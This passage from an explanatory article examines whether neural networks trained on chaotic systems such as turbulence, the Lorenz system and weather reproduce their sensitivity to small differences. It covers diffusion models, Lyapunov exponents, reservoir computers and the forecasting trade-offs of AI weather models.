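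The theorem assumes that the ideal denoiser for the true distribution stays within the limit, which Molinaro and colleagues can't prove for fluids. A limit of one would be enough for evenly spread outputs, where the slope of the ideal denoiser never exceeds one, but it would be too strict in other simple cases. If the only possible outputs were −1 and +1, the ideal denoiser would be tanh(y/σ²), where y is the noisy value and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Its slope at y = 0 is 1/σ², or 100 when σ is 0.1. A denoiser with a limit of one would generate many values between −1 and +1 that never occur.

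### Five turbulent flows

Molinaro and colleagues tested GenCFD on five three-dimensional flows:

- the Taylor–Green vortex, a standard test in which smooth swirls break up into turbulence
- a cylindrical shear flow
- a jet from a nozzle, which the network has to generate from the injection speed alone
- a shock wave hitting a dense cloud of gas
- air rising from heated ground in the lowest layer of the atmosphere

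They compared it with three networks trained on squared error. One was a UViT, the architecture GenCFD uses as its denoiser. The others were a Fourier neural operator, which processes a flow as a sum of waves, and a version of that operator with added convolutional layers.

The squared-error networks smeared out the small vortices. On the Taylor–Green vortex, their predicted distribution of velocities at a point collapsed to a single value, whereas GenCFD reproduced the spread. GenCFD's errors in the variance were about ten times smaller. Results were similar for the other four flows.

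Because the UViT is in both groups being compared, the difference comes mainly from how the networks were trained. This is good evidence that squared error leads to averaged flows, but weaker evidence for the insensitivity hypothesis, because a shortage of data could have the same effect. If the starting states in the training set are further apart than the tiny changes δ, the data contain no examples of how the flow responds to such changes, and a network can't learn the response whatever its Lipschitz constant.

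Molinaro and colleagues call the hypothesis a postulate and leave a more rigorous investigation to future work. They offer two reasons to believe it besides the edge of chaos.

### Spectral bias and bounded gradients

Spectral bias is the tendency of networks to learn broad patterns before fine detail. Chakraborty, Mohan and Maulik (2025), in *Binned Spectral Power Loss for Improved Prediction of Chaotic Systems*, trace much of it to the squared error. Most of the energy in a flow is in its large swirls, so getting those right reduces the loss most. Their loss adds a term that sorts the energy by swirl size and penalises the relative error in each size band. If the network completely misses a band containing a ten-thousandth of the energy, the squared error hardly changes, but the relative error in that band is 100 per cent.

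With this loss, the same architectures reproduced fine detail much better in two- and three-dimensional turbulence and in the flow over an aircraft wing section. Spectral bias therefore comes at least partly from the loss and isn't a fixed limit of networks. However, a network could produce realistic small vortices without being sensitive to its input, if it produced the same ones for two slightly different starting states. In the toy problem, the fine detail is the way the output varies with the input, so fine detail and sensitivity are the same thing.

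The other reason is that training needs bounded gradients, which depend on the same Jacobians as the Lyapunov exponent. Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021) proved in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* that gradients stay bounded if a recurrent network settles into a resting state or a cycle, but always diverge over long sequences if the network is chaotic.

This might seem to confirm that trainable networks can't be chaotic, but Mikhaeil and colleagues draw a different conclusion. Forcing every exponent to be zero or negative keeps the gradients under control, but it also rules out chaos, so the network fits chaotic data very poorly. They instead shorten the sequences over which gradients can grow. At regular intervals during training, they replace the network's state with one calculated from the data. The interval they recommend is

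ln 2 / λ

where λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent of the data. Over this time a small difference doubles on average, so the gradients have little chance to explode.

They tested this on the Lorenz system, a simplified three-equation model of convection from 1963 that became the standard example of chaos. One network reproduced the system well when they reset its state every 30 steps, but not every 5 or 200. The best interval was close to the formula's value for all three types of network they tried, and also for a temperature record from a weather station in Jena. Limiting the size of the gradients, the usual remedy, worked much worse. The need for bounded gradients therefore restricts how networks are trained on chaotic data but doesn't force their exponents to zero.

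### One large step or many small ones

Whether a network can reproduce chaos with a moderate Lipschitz constant depends on how far ahead it predicts in each application. The largest exponent of the Lorenz system is about 0.906 per unit of time, so over ten units a small difference grows by a factor of e^9.06, or about 8,600. A network that predicts ten units ahead in a single application must stretch differences by that full factor, while one that takes 1,000 steps of 0.01 needs an average stretch of only 1.009 per step.

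| Length of one step | Steps to cover ten time units | Exponent per step | Average stretch per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9.06 | 8,600 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.906 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.091 | 1.095 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.009 | 1.009 |

All four networks would describe the same chaotic system. If the researcher counted each application of the network as one step, the last network's exponent would be very close to zero. It couldn't be exactly zero, because then the total stretch after 1,000 steps would be 1 instead of 8,600.

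Some states also stretch small perturbations by more than the average. When all three Lorenz variables are close to zero, a single time step of 0.01 stretches a perturbation in the most sensitive direction by about 15 per cent. The Lipschitz constant of the step is therefore at least about 1.15, and forcing it down to one would remove the chaos.

Small time steps are common in practice. *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (2024) trains networks on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a chaotic equation for a wavy front. A small difference between two states takes about 12 of the network's steps to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), so each step needs to stretch it by a factor of only about 1.08 on average.

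Molinaro and colleagues' map S takes the starting state directly to a much later flow, so their argument applies most strongly to large time steps. But small steps help less in turbulence than in the Lorenz system, because the smallest swirls amplify differences fastest. A network that resolves them needs very short steps to keep the amplification per step small.

### Networks that reproduce positive exponents

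Pathak, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Using Machine Learning to Replicate Chaotic Attractors and Calculate Lyapunov Exponents*, trained reservoir computers of 300 neurons each on 5,000 examples to predict the state of the Lorenz system 0.02 time units ahead. They then fed each prediction back in as the next input and calculated the network's Lyapunov exponents.

Two reservoirs that differed only in the scale of their random connections both gave good short-term forecasts of the Lorenz system before drifting away from the true path, as any forecast of a chaotic system eventually does. One then kept behaving like the Lorenz system, while the other settled into a repeating cycle.

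| | Largest exponent per time unit | Second exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Successful reservoir | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Failed reservoir | 0.01 | −0.1 |

The network that failed had an exponent near zero. Its random connections had a larger scale than those of the successful network (1.45 compared with 1.2), so this scale didn't determine how chaotic the network was once it ran on its own predictions.

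The largest exponent per step of 0.02 is 0.018 for the successful reservoir and 0.0002 for the failed one. Reporting only that both are close to zero would hide the fact that the successful network is chaotic and the failed one is periodic.

Pathak and colleagues also reproduced all of the many positive exponents of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. These networks had fixed internal connections, and the systems were much simpler than three-dimensional turbulence. But the results show that a trained network can be as sensitive as a chaotic system.

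### Do AI weather models amplify small errors?

Weather is the hardest test so far. Physics-based models predict that very small errors in the starting state grow much faster than large ones. These errors grow first in storm clouds, then spread to larger weather systems, and after about two weeks make even the largest patterns unpredictable. This is the butterfly effect in the strict sense. It is stronger than ordinary chaos, in which small errors grow at the same rate whatever their size.

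Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found that AI weather prediction did not reproduce this effect and wrongly suggested that the weather is predictable without limit. Their 2026 follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, started each of six AI models from five nearly identical states, which differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty in weather observations, and compared the results with a physics-based model.

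In the most detailed physics-based simulation, the energy of the wind differences grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours, so the differences themselves grew about 300-fold, or about 18-fold per six-hour step. None of the AI models reproduced this in a physically consistent way. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no fast growth. GraphCast and some others did, but it came from numerical noise spread evenly over the map instead of from storms. In FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the growth disappeared when Selz and Craig ran the models on a CPU instead of a GPU.

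After about 48 hours, however, differences grew about as fast in all the AI models as in the physics-based one, with their energy doubling roughly once a day. The AI models are therefore chaotic, although they miss the fastest growth. According to *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), errors in Pangu-Weather take about a day to double. For the version that predicts 24 hours ahead, this gives an exponent of about 0.69 per forecast, which is clearly not zero.

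Whether an error grows also depends on its direction, as in random linear networks. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather's first step strongly damps small random changes to the input, whereas carefully chosen changes grow from the start.

Some newer models produce a range of forecasts by drawing random numbers. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them, running 50 five-day forecasts with each. At scales of thousands of kilometres, the forecasts spread apart at a realistic rate. At scales of about 400 km, the forecasts from three models differed as much as they could from the start, so the test couldn't show whether those models amplify small differences. The fourth, NeuralGCM-ENS, started with much smaller differences, but they didn't grow as they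 should.

A realistic spread in such models doesn't show that the network amplifies errors, because the random numbers can produce the spread directly. Molinaro and colleagues describe this mechanism for GenCFD. When Selz and Craig tested GenCast, a diffusion model, they avoided it by using the same random numbers for every forecast. GenCast then amplified the tiny differences only weakly, and the growth was noise. The weather results therefore partly support the insensitivity hypothesis for the smallest differences, even though the same models have positive exponents for larger ones.

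### Less chaotic networks can forecast better

Networks appear to miss the butterfly effect because of their training data. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, tested this on the two-scale Lorenz 96 system, a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks with the same architecture and squared-error loss, and varied only the data. Some networks were trained on all the variables and others on only the slow ones, and successive states were 1, 5 or 10 solver steps apart.

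The network trained on complete data reproduced the system's largest exponents fairly well, and tiny errors grew at least as fast in it as in the real system. This contradicts the view that squared error alone makes a network insensitive. The network given only the slow variables, sampled every ten solver steps, had an exponent about eight times too small, yet its forecasts of those variables were about seven times more accurate.

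Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the network not being given the fast variables, whose errors grow quickly in the real system and spread to the slow ones. The network learns the fast variables' average effect on the slow ones without inheriting their errors. It therefore models the system less accurately but is better at forecasting the slow variables, which are the part people care about.

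They found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which has versions that predict 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours ahead. As the step got shorter, small errors grew faster and approached the behaviour of the physics-based model. But forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days with the one-hour version, compared with 9.3 days with the 24-hour version. The one-hour version has to run 24 times as often, so its mistakes can build up more, which could explain part of the difference. In Lorenz 96, the missing variables matter separately from the step length, since networks that saw only the slow variables still mostly lacked fast error growth at the shortest step.

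### The task sets the exponent

If a network with a Lipschitz constant of about one can only predict the average of a turbulent flow, it performs badly at predicting the flow itself. Molinaro and colleagues' argument therefore counts against the principle it starts from, that networks perform best at an exponent of zero. They acknowledge the tension between keeping the constant near one and fitting a chaotic flow, but treat it as a reason why networks fail, not as evidence that the best exponent differs between tasks.

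*Unrolled gradients in disguise* by Janvier and Meunier (2026) compares the two demands directly for networks that learn a system's rate of change. If the learned rate is wrong by at most ε and its Lipschitz constant is L, the error in the forecast after a time t is at most

(ε / L)(e^(Lt) − 1)

With ε = 0.01 and t = 5, this limit is about 1.5 for L = 1 and about 110 for L = 2. A less sensitive network therefore has a lower limit, but ε rises if L is too small. Janvier and Meunier note that forcing a network to shrink all differences suits systems that settle down, but not chaotic ones. They also show that training over several steps at once implicitly pushes the network's Jacobian, and so its sensitivity, towards the true system's, at least in the direction the system is moving.

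A network meant to imitate the long-run behaviour of the Lorenz system should therefore have an exponent of about 0.91 per time unit, but a network that forecasts only the slow variables of Lorenz 96 does better with an exponent well below the true one.

For a single forecast far ahead, the best network can be almost insensitive to its input. Suppose a network has to predict the logistic map at r = 4 from a starting value known only to within 0.001. Differences double per step on average, so after 12 steps the possible outcomes cover the whole range from 0 to 1 several times over. The forecast with the lowest squared error is then close to 0.5 for every input, and a network that always returns 0.5 has a Lipschitz constant of zero. To forecast the same system one step ahead, the best network has to follow the map's slope, which reaches 4.
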